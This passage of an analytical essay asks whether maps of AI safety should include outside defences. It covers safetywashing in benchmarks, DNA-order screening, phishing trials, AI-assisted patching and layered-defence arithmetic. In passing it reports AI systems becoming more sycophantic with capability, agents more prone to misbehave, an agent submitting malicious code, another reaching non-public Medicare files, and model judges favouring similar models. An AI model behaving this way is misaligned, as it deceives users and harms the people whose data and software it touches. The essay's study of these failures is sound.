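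This argument only partly supports the outermost layer. One technique, filtering the training data, can address both hate speech and bomb instructions. A DNA check and a lesson on phishing share an aim but no technique. The Safety Conception includes research on both, but it explains less about why they belong together than about why different kinds of work on the models do.

In their argument about harm reduction, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each following a different definition of AI safety. The community that follows the Safety Conception chooses projects solely by how much harm it expects them to prevent. The other two use the same criterion, but one considers only catastrophic harms and the other only engineering methods, so they rule out some good projects without comparing them.

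The conclusion almost follows from the setup, because a community that always picks the best project can hardly do better by ruling some out. But real communities have limited time and expertise. A panel of machine-learning researchers may be good at judging a proposal on interpreting models and bad at judging one on hospital preparedness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence on whether a wider definition would improve such a panel's choices.

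They answer the worry that work on catastrophic risks would lose priority. Under their definition, such work would no longer take priority automatically, but it still would whenever it promised to prevent more harm than other work. They suspect that it often would not. Readers who expect catastrophic risks to dominate any honest comparison can still accept the definition without giving up their priorities.

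The rival conceptions, as their critics describe them, don't exclude the outermost layer either. The Catastrophic Conception would include DNA screening, because it could stop a pandemic, but leave out most scam prevention. The Engineering Conception could include software patching and hardware verification, because safety engineers also study a system's surroundings. Whichever of the three definitions a mapmaker chooses, they still have to decide how far the map extends into society.

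### Dilution and relabelling

One objection to including resilience is that AI safety is a small field, while the fields resilience would add, such as cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, are enormous. In the forum post that expanded on the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and his co-author counted a handful of people working on models that avoid gaining unnecessary power and nobody working on AI that could do original moral philosophy. A funder who put such topics in one budget with the larger fields might overlook them.

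The danger depends on how people use the map. A small topic with its own entry stays visible however many entries surround it, unless someone adds up the areas or every project competes for the same money before the same reviewers. The main part of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, for example, has six pages on resilience and four on control, partly because Bengio and colleagues moved ecosystem monitoring from control to resilience. Someone who took length as a sign of priority would conclude that literacy and incident reports had become a higher priority than controlling dangerous AI systems.

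A second complaint is that the outermost layer consists of other people's work under a new name. Epidemiologists and fraud investigators may reasonably resent seeing their fields listed as branches of AI safety. A government could also relabel its existing cybersecurity budget and announce a large investment in AI safety without spending more.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest a better way to see the relationship. They treat AI safety as a recent part of a much older tradition of making technology safe, which includes aviation and medicine. On that view, a map that links to biosecurity is pointing readers to an older field with more experience to draw on. The map can make this clear by naming each item's home field and stating what AI has changed about the item. For patching, the change is a surge in newly discovered flaws. If a mapmaker can't name any change, the entry is probably existing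 work under a new label.

### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting work as safety research when it does little for safety in particular. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for it in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models, by checking whether the models that scored well on safety were simply the more capable ones.

They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table *B* with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the direction PC₁ along which the models differed most. A model's position in that direction is its capabilities score:

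capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, then measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

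Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise ordinary moral norms, had an 82% correlation with model capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was 81%. By comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Other benchmarks measured something separate from capability. A test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, had a correlation of −67%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

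The choice of measure can matter more than the topic. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Two measures of it, the Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error, had correlations with accuracy of 95.5% and 20%, respectively. The Brier score also improves when a model is right more often, so a larger model can score better without judging its own uncertainty any better.

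For research on overseeing stronger AI, Ren and colleagues examined two datasets that researchers often used in experiments. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. Their correlations with capability were 78% and 89%, respectively. Ren and colleagues concluded that many oversight methods were repackaged ways of making models answer questions better. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the correlations support. They show that researchers can't use these datasets to distinguish better oversight from a better model, but a method could still improve oversight without the improvement being visible in the results.

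In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning that the ability to oversee highly intelligent systems is not uniquely valuable for safety, because developers could use it to push capabilities beyond what humans can reliably monitor.

So the item on the list that a narrow map would most readily include is also the most exposed to safetywashing. Most of the others are much less exposed, because training a larger model does not screen more DNA orders or teach anyone to recognise a scam. AI-assisted patching is an exception. A more capable model finds more flaws, so a company could describe an ordinary product launch as a contribution to society's defences.

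Ren and colleagues proposed defining AI safety, within machine learning, as research goals that can be measured separately from general progress in capability. Their definition is an additionality test that compares safety work with capabilities research. A mapmaker who uses additionality to exclude biosecurity should, to be consistent, also apply it to work on the developers' side of the map.

#### What followed

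Later studies found more problems with safety benchmarks, though not always the same one. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own. This resembles the sycophancy result, and it means general progress can't be relied on to deliver safety.

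*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and Shang, 2026) tested whether four benchmarks for agent safety were interchangeable. The three that covered the most models ranked the same 18 models differently. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18, so the apparent trade-off between them came from the small sample. After adjusting for general knowledge, the strongest remaining agreement was between two tests that both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests.

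In the largest of these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Model rankings from safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues point out that some of these benchmarks may be invalid, or that their designers may have had different but reasonable ideas of the same concept.

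They also found that models' accuracy scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, track their reasoning rankings more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies were using part of BBQ as a safety measure even though it tracked capability. Two years later, Desai and colleagues reported that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in commercial model releases.

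A safety label on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the work behind it. This matters to anyone who puts a project at the core of a map because it improved a benchmark score, but demands special justification for including an incident database.

### Three designs for a map

A mapmaker can include the outermost layer in full, put it in a marked border zone, or draw a separate map and link the two.

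**Full inclusion** puts all ten items on one map. It fits the Safety Conception best and lets a funder compare a new safeguard with a defence against the same threat. The mapmaker has to understand fields from virology to insurance, or find people who do, and label each item clearly enough that readers don't mistake the cybersecurity industry for alignment research.

A marked border zone on the map can hold items that fit only partly. A workable rule uses only the object and method tests. An item that passes both goes in the main area, any other item that at least partly passes either test goes in the border zone, and one that fails both gets a pointer to another field. Purpose and additionality appear as notes beside each entry. They make poor entry requirements because a researcher can change a stated purpose by rewriting an abstract, and additionality can change with another field's budget.

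**A separate linked map** leaves the technical map as it is and gives resilience its own map, probably organised by threat. Specialists can maintain each map, and the two can use different methods of counting. However, some work belongs on both. Adding a watermark would go on one map and detecting it on the other, and many readers will open only one.

| Design | Where the ten items go | Best suited to | Main cost |
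|---|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | All on one map | Funders who want to reduce harm by any means | Needs expertise in many fields |
| Marked border zone | Four in the main area, four in the border zone, two as pointers | Maps of technical research | Makes important work look marginal |
| Separate linked map | Split between two maps, with some on both | Communities that already have their own specialists | Readers may see only half |

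Under the border-zone rule, the main area holds watermark detection, agent identifiers, usage measurement and research on overseeing stronger AI. Patching, DNA screening, incident databases and hardware verification go in the border zone, while literacy campaigns and compensation schemes become pointers. Under any rule, a map of research should list studies of campaigns and schemes, not the campaigns and schemes themselves. For example, a pointer might lead to trials of whether lessons on scams work. Such trials need social scientists more than engineers.

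Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably object to the border zone, because they criticise the field for treating topics such as bias and misinformation as marginal. The objection has some force, since readers tend to see the edge of a map as less important, whatever is written beside it. A mapmaker can reduce the problem by describing border items in as much detail as the others and stating that their position reflects the map's scope.

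With that precaution, the border zone is the best default for a map of technical research. It gives a machine-learning student a clear main area while still showing the defences that the student's work may depend on. A foundation choosing how to prevent AI-assisted pandemics needs a map that fully includes resilience work, because the border zone would put DNA screening at the edge even if it were the best thing to fund.

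## Checking whether measures outside the developer work

A foundation thinking of funding a measure in the outermost layer, such as DNA screening, needs to know how well it works, but the quality of the evidence varies a lot. Researchers have tested a few measures in randomised trials. For others, the main evidence is a single incident or a company's account of its own programme.

A mapmaker can rate each entry separately on the kind of evidence behind it and the size of its effect. The evidence might be a trial that compares people with and without the measure, a test of a tool on prepared cases, a company report, or a single case, or there might be none. A single score for "strength" would mix up the two ratings, because researchers can study a measure thoroughly and find that it does little.

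The outcome measured also matters. Screening software protects nobody if suppliers don't run it, and a software fix protects only the machines that have it. Far more of the evidence is about whether a tool works than about whether fewer people come to harm.

### Avoidance: screening DNA orders

AI tools that design proteins could undermine DNA-synthesis screening by generating variants of dangerous proteins that the screening software may not recognise. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used an open-source AI model to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to *Study*, a German news report from heise online.

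Before any update, some of the tools could not detect such variants reliably, and thousands got through. A team from several sectors then wrote and deployed improvements. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, another account of the project, reports that the updated tools detected, on average, 97% of the variants that computer measures rated as more likely to work like the natural protein.

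This is good evidence that software makers can close a gap once researchers have found it. It is harder to tell how much the update improved detection, because "thousands" counts missed variants of every kind, while 97% is the detection rate for the most worrying ones. An average can also hide a weak tool. If three systems caught everything and the fourth caught 88%, the average would be 97%, but a supplier using the fourth would still miss about one variant in eight.

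The test also covered only the software, not how many suppliers installed the updates, what their staff do with a flagged order, or whether a customer who is turned away tries another company. A map can therefore record that the tool clearly improved in testing, but should leave its effect on attacks blank.

### Avoidance: identity checks

DNA suppliers also check who is ordering, which a test of their sequence software doesn't cover. An auditor could test these identity checks by placing harmless orders under invented identities and counting how many suppliers notice. Social networks that ask users to prove they are human could count fake accounts before and after introducing the check, but if they count only the fakes they catch, they will miss the ones that fool it.

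AI companies also check identities. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI would soon require members of Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, to log in with hardware security keys, physical devices that help prove who is signing in. This is a diffusion measure because it controls access to a model. It is also a plan, so a map shouldn't record it as a result. A map should mark the effect of a check as "unmeasured" until someone compares misuse with and without it.

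### Defence: phishing training

Researchers have tested staff training against phishing unusually carefully. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. Over eight months in 2023, the health system sent 19,789 employees simulated phishing emails about once a month. An employee who clicked the link failed that round.

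The health system had randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups. In four of them, people who clicked saw a training page straight away. The pages were either static or interactive, and either generic or tailored to the email the person had fallen for. People in the control group saw an ordinary error message.

Employees in the training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, averaged over ten emails. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between the emails, their odds of failing were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The benefit is therefore probably real but small. If training cut the odds by the same proportion in the invented spear-phishing example, the 5% success rate would fall to about 4.5%.

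The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Training made almost no difference to how many people clicked on the holiday email, with failure rates of 30% to 32% in the trained groups and 31% in the control group. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once, so an attacker who keeps trying can expect to fool a large share of the staff eventually. Language models let attackers do this with little effort.

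Part of the explanation is that few people learned anything. Only employees who clicked received training, about one in ten in a typical round. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of failing than others in the interactive groups, but people who finish a lesson voluntarily may be more careful to begin with. For static pages, each additional completed lesson was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing.

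Ho and colleagues also found that employees who had recently taken the mandatory annual security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it long ago. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because the timing of the course was not randomized.

The trial covers one employer and measures clicks rather than breaches. The security team also configured the email system to let the simulated messages through, so the results apply to phishing emails that get past spam filters. These limits are modest for someone mapping the field, because another large study supports the same conclusion. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training them when they clicked on a simulated phishing email did not make them more resilient, and it could even make them more susceptible.

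Smaller studies have found more benefit from training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an earlier field experiment with 355 university students and staff in which mindfulness-based lessons worked better than rule-based lessons or no lessons. Ho and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between studies comes from their settings. Laboratory volunteers may spend several minutes on material that a busy employee closes at once.

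Lain and colleagues found more encouraging results for reporting. When employees could flag suspicious emails, the company detected new phishing campaigns quickly, the extra work was manageable, and people kept reporting over long periods. One alert employee can protect colleagues who haven't opened the email yet, so the defence doesn't depend on everybody being careful. Training and reporting should therefore have separate entries on a map, even though companies often buy them together.

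These results should also lower expectations for AI literacy campaigns. A public campaign differs from a training page in many ways, so the trials don't settle whether a campaign would work. They do show that a lesson can reach thousands of people and change little, and that detecting this requires a control group.

### Defence: automated patching in a contest

The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code based on real open-source projects, where the organisers had planted 63 flaws (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

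Together the systems found 54 (86%) of the planted flaws and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Some press coverage, including CyberScoop's, gives 77% and 61% for the final because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total. The figures combine all seven teams, so they overstate what an organisation could expect from any one system.

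The systems were quick and cheap. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C. The teams supplied 11 patches for these, all for Java, according to CyberScoop. On planted flaws, the systems had done about equally well in both languages. Six flaws are too few to prove that real C code is harder, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about using planted flaws as a guide to real ones.

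A contest also leaves out much of the work. In an ordinary project, a maintainer has to read the patch, decide whether to accept it, and release a new version. Users then have to install it.

### Defence: flaws that AI finds and people have to fix

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The company had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings from those projects that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were of high or critical severity.

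Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said the number was low because many of the reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who would write the fixes were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

Later counts can show how much the recency of the reports mattered. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a security mailing list in May, reproduced the company's figures for flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) has since updated those figures.

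| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic's policy is to give maintainers about 90 days before publishing a flaw, and that period had ended for all the May reports by November. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws on the May list, maintainers would have fixed under 40% of that list in more than five months. The age of the reports therefore explains only part of the gap.

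Some reports did not need a patch. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 straight to maintainers without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing and had analysed 34 by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

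Stenberg's experience is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that 94% of the findings it reviewed were real, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's rate comes from security firms that check findings first, and it includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that a maintainer decides not to fix. It therefore overstates the share of reports that lead to a useful repair, which is what a maintainer cares about.

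Outsiders can make partial checks. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its ledger of individual findings. In September the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202. By November, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the dashboard showed 629, but he could find only 217 in the ledger. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

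Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anyone who includes a count of "serious" flaws in a map should therefore state who rated them.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check later that the details haven't changed. But a hash can't show whether a finding is serious, so for now the best evidence on Glasswing comes from the company that runs it.

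### Defence: who writes the fix

Organisations that fix their own code have patched flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that companies run on their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to these companies employing the people who do the repairs, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers.

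Another approach is to send volunteer maintainers a finished patch along with the report. Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded with the security company Trail of Bits, pays engineers to do this. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists 64 proposed code changes in the first week, of which maintainers accepted 37 (58%). The engineers also filed 51 issues, and maintainers closed 19 (37%) with a fix.

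The comparison favours sending a patch, but the evidence is weak. The engineers chose which problems to send as patches, and some of the accepted changes added tests or features without fixing any flaw. The projects had also volunteered, so their maintainers probably welcomed help more than most.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives much larger numbers for Codex Security, a tool that had scanned over 30,000 codebases by June. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic process had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. Roughly 95,000 software flaws received public identifiers, known as CVEs, between January and mid-November 2026, so most of OpenAI's half a million findings must be either minor problems or flaws in private code that never get a CVE. The company does not say how many an attacker could have used.

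### Defence: from a patch to a protected machine

Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, and the company notes that this doesn't mean users have widely installed it. Users have many fixes to install. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November 2026, after averaging around 100 a month in 2025.

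A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports Google's finding that at least one criminal operation can turn a newly released patch into a working attack without human involvement. People who install updates slowly may therefore be at more risk just after a patch is released than before. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, has responded by letting paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished testing them. This gets patches to customers sooner but leaves them to find any mistakes.

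Some evidence also suggests that AI tools tend to find the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have seen several cases where a researcher independently discovered a flaw that an AI tool had already found. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. If researchers with similar tools keep finding the same flaws, attackers probably will too. This affects the offence-defence balance by making it more valuable for defenders to fix the flaws they find and more dangerous to leave them open.

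None of these programmes has shown that fewer attacks succeed. The contest measured patches, and the company reports count findings and fixes. For AI-assisted patching, a map can record a successful tool test and several company reports, and mark the effect on breaches as unmeasured.

### Defence: single cases of review and fraud detection

During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code from an AI agent. This is a direct example of a defence outside the developer, since the maintainer needed no access to the model or the company that built it. We can't tell from one rejection how many other maintainers would have accepted the code, and careful review takes time from the same volunteers who are struggling with bug reports.

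Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Anthropic doesn't say whether the bank's existing checks would have caught the fraud, how many frauds the model missed, or how many legitimate transfers it delayed. A bank could answer these questions by running a trial that used the model on a random half of its transfers.

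Cases like these show that a defence is possible, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it works, because companies are more likely to publicise a fraud they stopped than one they missed.

### Defence: content provenance and detection

Evidence about content provenance needs to cover four steps. A camera or an AI system has to attach a record of the file's origin, and every app that edits or hosts the file has to preserve it. Viewers then have to notice the record and draw the right conclusion. If each step worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, the record would help with only 24% of files. A laboratory study of how people react to a label tests only the last step.

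Adoption is the weak point, though the evidence for this is mainly the expert judgement in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Counting the files that still carry a readable record after people share them would provide better evidence and show how quickly adoption is improving.

Detectors that look for signs of AI in unmarked files have a different problem. Because most files on a typical platform are genuine, most of a detector's warnings can be wrong. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are AI fakes, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine images. It will flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine images, so only 16% of its warnings will be right. A detector can therefore do well in a test with equal numbers of real and fake images and still be of little use to moderators.

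To judge a test of a detector, a mapmaker needs to know the false alarm rate and the mix of files tested. A study of provenance measures its effect on deception only if it follows the record from the camera to the viewer's belief.

### Remedy: incident reporting

Some attacks succeed before any patch exists. Help Net Security reports that a group Google suspects of links to China exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter, software for managing servers, for more than two months before the manufacturer released a fix. By then the affected organisations needed to find the intruder and repair the damage, which they could start only once they knew about the attack.

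The same delay affects incidents that AI systems cause. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public Medicare files, and the Australian government learned of it in September, so it couldn't begin to limit the consequences for at least two months. The dates alone don't show whether the delay was in noticing the access or in reporting it. Better monitoring would help with the first, and a legal deadline for notification would help with the second.

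A single incident can't show that a reporting rule would reduce harm. A useful first statistic would be how long affected organisations take to hear about an incident, measured over many cases. Regulators could compare this figure before and after a new rule. They should expect reported incidents to rise after a good rule comes in, and shouldn't treat the rise as a sign that AI has become more dangerous.

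Cybersecurity already has a reporting system that helps people decide which flaws to fix first. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Hackaday reports that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws given identifiers in 2026 had reached the list by mid-November. A company that can't install every update can start with the listed flaws. CISA also sets deadlines for federal agencies, and in November it gave them three days to fix a newly exploited flaw in OpenSSH.

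The list shows that incident reports can reduce an impossible task to a manageable one. But it is incomplete by design, because it contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Its existence also doesn't prove that agencies meet the deadlines or suffer fewer breaches as a result.

Reporting also depends on people being willing to come forward. At a conference in Dublin in 2026, the psychologist Nicola Fox Hamilton said that blaming scam victims deepens the harm and teaches them to stay silent next time. Help Net Security's summary gives this as an expert's view, without data. If she is right, a campaign that presents fraud as something careful people avoid could reduce reporting.

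### Remedy: recovery

Neither the phishing trials nor the patching programmes followed an organisation from a breach until it was working normally again, so evidence on recovery has to come mostly from disruptions unrelated to AI. Much of that evidence should also apply to disruptions involving AI. A backup restores lost files whether a person or an AI wrote the malware, and a hospital generator works however the power failed.

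It will carry over less well if AI allows attackers to hit many organisations at once, because the victims would compete for the same specialists and spare equipment. Attackers can already reach many organisations at once through a shared supplier. In November 2026, according to Help Net Security, an attacker planted malware through Optimizely, whose tools run on other companies' websites, and reached 178 organisations, including the BBC and CNN. A drill in which one company restores its own systems would be weak evidence of how 178 would manage together.

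Organisations can measure recovery more easily than most other parts of the layer. They can switch a system off, restore it from backup, and record how long that takes and how much data is missing. Regulators could collect the results and run larger drills with several organisations at once. These tests would still measure only readiness, and a real attack might damage the backups too.

The baseline for harms such as overreliance on AI or emotional dependence on a chatbot is uncertain. AISI says reliable data is lacking on how people use advanced AI in different sectors and what effects this has. This part of the layer is still a research plan, because AISI has not yet published results from its planned tests of solutions.

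### Marks for a map

The table gives the marks that this evidence supports, along with the study that would do most to improve each one.

| Entry | Kind of evidence | Measured effect | Most useful next study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screening | Tool test | 97% average detection of the likeliest variants after an update | Audit of suppliers with harmless orders |
| Identity checks | Plans and requirements | Unmeasured | Comparison of misuse with and without checks |
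| Phishing training | Randomised trials | Small or none | Trial of interactive lessons that people have to finish |
| Staff reports of phishing | Long field study at one company | Fast detection of new campaigns | Trial that counts breaches |
| AI-assisted patching | Contest and company reports | Many fixes, but few in open-source projects | Count of attacks on patched and unpatched projects |
| Review of code from AI agents | Single case | One rejection | Repeated tests with many maintainers |
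| Content provenance | Expert judgement on adoption | Unmeasured | Count of records that survive sharing |
| Incident reporting | Single cases and an official list | Unmeasured | Time from incident to notification |
| Recovery | Experience from before AI | Unmeasured for AI-assisted attacks | Joint drills with several organisations |

Phishing training has the best evidence in the table but one of the least encouraging results, so a funder who looked only for well-supported entries would put money into it. That is the reason to keep the kind of evidence separate from the size of the effect.

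A programme with more applicants than it can serve can gather better evidence without spending much. More than 30 open-source projects joined Patch the Planet at the start, and Trail of Bits invited others to apply. If the organisers chose at random which applicants to help first, the projects still waiting would form a control group. After six months, anyone could compare how many serious flaws remained open in each group and whether attackers had used any of them.

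## Estimating how much protection the layer adds

Even a good trial of one measure would not show how much protection the whole outermost layer adds, because that also depends on how much harm gets past the developers' own safeguards. Nobody has measured this for a real threat. A calculation with invented numbers can still show which quantities matter most.

### Three inner layers and one outer layer

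Suppose a company has three safeguards against the use of its model for fraud. It trains the model to refuse, filters the outputs and monitors accounts, and each safeguard misses 20% of attempts. If they fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of attempts get past all three. If banks' fraud checks, which belong to the outermost layer, miss half of those, 0.4% remain.

That makes the outermost layer look like a small addition, because halving the number of frauds only reduces them from 80 to 40 in every 10,000 attempts.

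Real safeguards often fail together, though. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the fraudster has a stolen copy of the model's weights, which defeats all three safeguards at once:

share past the inner layers = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 5.76%

The value of the banks' checks now depends on whether the stolen copy also helps the fraudster get past them. If the banks run their checks on the same model, the fraudster can test messages on the copy until one passes. The checks then help only in the other 95% of cases, and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 × 0.5 = 5.38% gets through. If the checks rely on something else, such as a phone call to the customer, they still stop half of what reaches them, and 2.88% gets through.

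| Invented case | Gets through without the outer layer | Gets through with it | Frauds stopped per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common cause | 0.8% | 0.4% | 40 |
| Common cause defeats the outer layer too | 5.76% | 5.38% | 38 |
| Common cause defeats only the inner layers | 5.76% | 2.88% | 288 |

The banks' checks are equally good on an ordinary day in all three cases, but they stop more than seven times as many frauds when they don't share the weakness of the safeguards in front of them. A general formula shows why:

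share that gets through = *c* × *g* + (1 − *c*) × *q* × *f*

Here *c* is the chance of the common cause, and *q* is the share that gets past the inner layers otherwise. The outer layer's failure rate is *g* when the common cause strikes and *f* otherwise. In the example, *c* is 5% and *q* is only 0.8%, so the layer's value depends almost entirely on *g*. To estimate that value, a mapmaker should therefore ask how well the layer works when all the developer's safeguards have failed.

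Improving the inner layers is a poor substitute for adding an outer one. If the company cut each safeguard's failure rate from 20% to 10%, about 5.1% of attempts would still get through, because someone with the stolen weights can bypass good safeguards as easily as bad ones. An outer layer that stopped only 12% of attempts would let slightly fewer through, as long as the stolen weights didn't weaken it.

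*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is 10% if their failures are perfectly correlated and one in ten billion if they are independent. The paper recommends that researchers often prioritise a technique whose failures are unlike the others', even if it fails more often. It covers AI safety techniques rather than bank checks, but its argument is probably the best theoretical reason to put the outermost layer on a map.

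Common causes of failure also occur in real accidents. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes an aircraft that broke up in the air while carrying a bomb with four safety mechanisms. The break-up made two of them ineffective and the fall disengaged another, leaving one. An engineer who had multiplied the four small failure rates together would have been far too confident that the bomb was safe.

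Work outside the developer is not automatically independent. Much of the newer work in the outermost layer uses AI, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when similar models write, defend and test software, the tester tends to miss the flaws that the builder introduced. The paper cites evidence from many pairs of models that their errors become more correlated as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models like itself. So as defenders adopt the same few top models, *g* may rise without anyone noticing.

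Similarity between attackers and defenders has the opposite effect. The OpenSSH cases suggest that similar tools find similar flaws, so a defender who fixes them in time is in more danger from an attacker with a different tool.

The layer also has no single failure rate. Updated DNA screening tools caught 97% of the most worrying variants in tests, while phishing training made almost no difference, so the calculation makes sense only for one threat at a time.

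### When open models catch up

A 5% chance of a common cause is reasonable for a theft, but not for a capability that is spreading. Once someone publishes an equally capable model without effective safeguards, any attacker can avoid the first company's refusals, filters and account checks by using that model instead, so *c* rises towards 100% for that capability. If *c* reaches 50%, about 50% of attempts get past the inner layers, and the outer layer reduces this to 25%. At 100%, only the outer layer is left, and if it fails half the time, half of all attempts succeed.

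When this happens depends on the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the term in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Like Bernardi and colleagues, she thinks falling costs make a rule about a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, much harder to enforce than a rule about the frontier.

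Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Governments could track it at first, but eventually anyone with a large plot of land would come under suspicion, since soil contains traces of uranium. She estimated that AI capabilities often took only a couple of years to move from a world-class cluster to a high-end gaming chip. An August 2025 analysis, listed on the *Open-weight models* page of the research organisation Epoch AI, put the figure at a year or less.

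Estimates of the buffer now differ by subject. On Epoch AI's combined index of general ability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores is about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An October 2026 Epoch AI analysis of cyber capabilities found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

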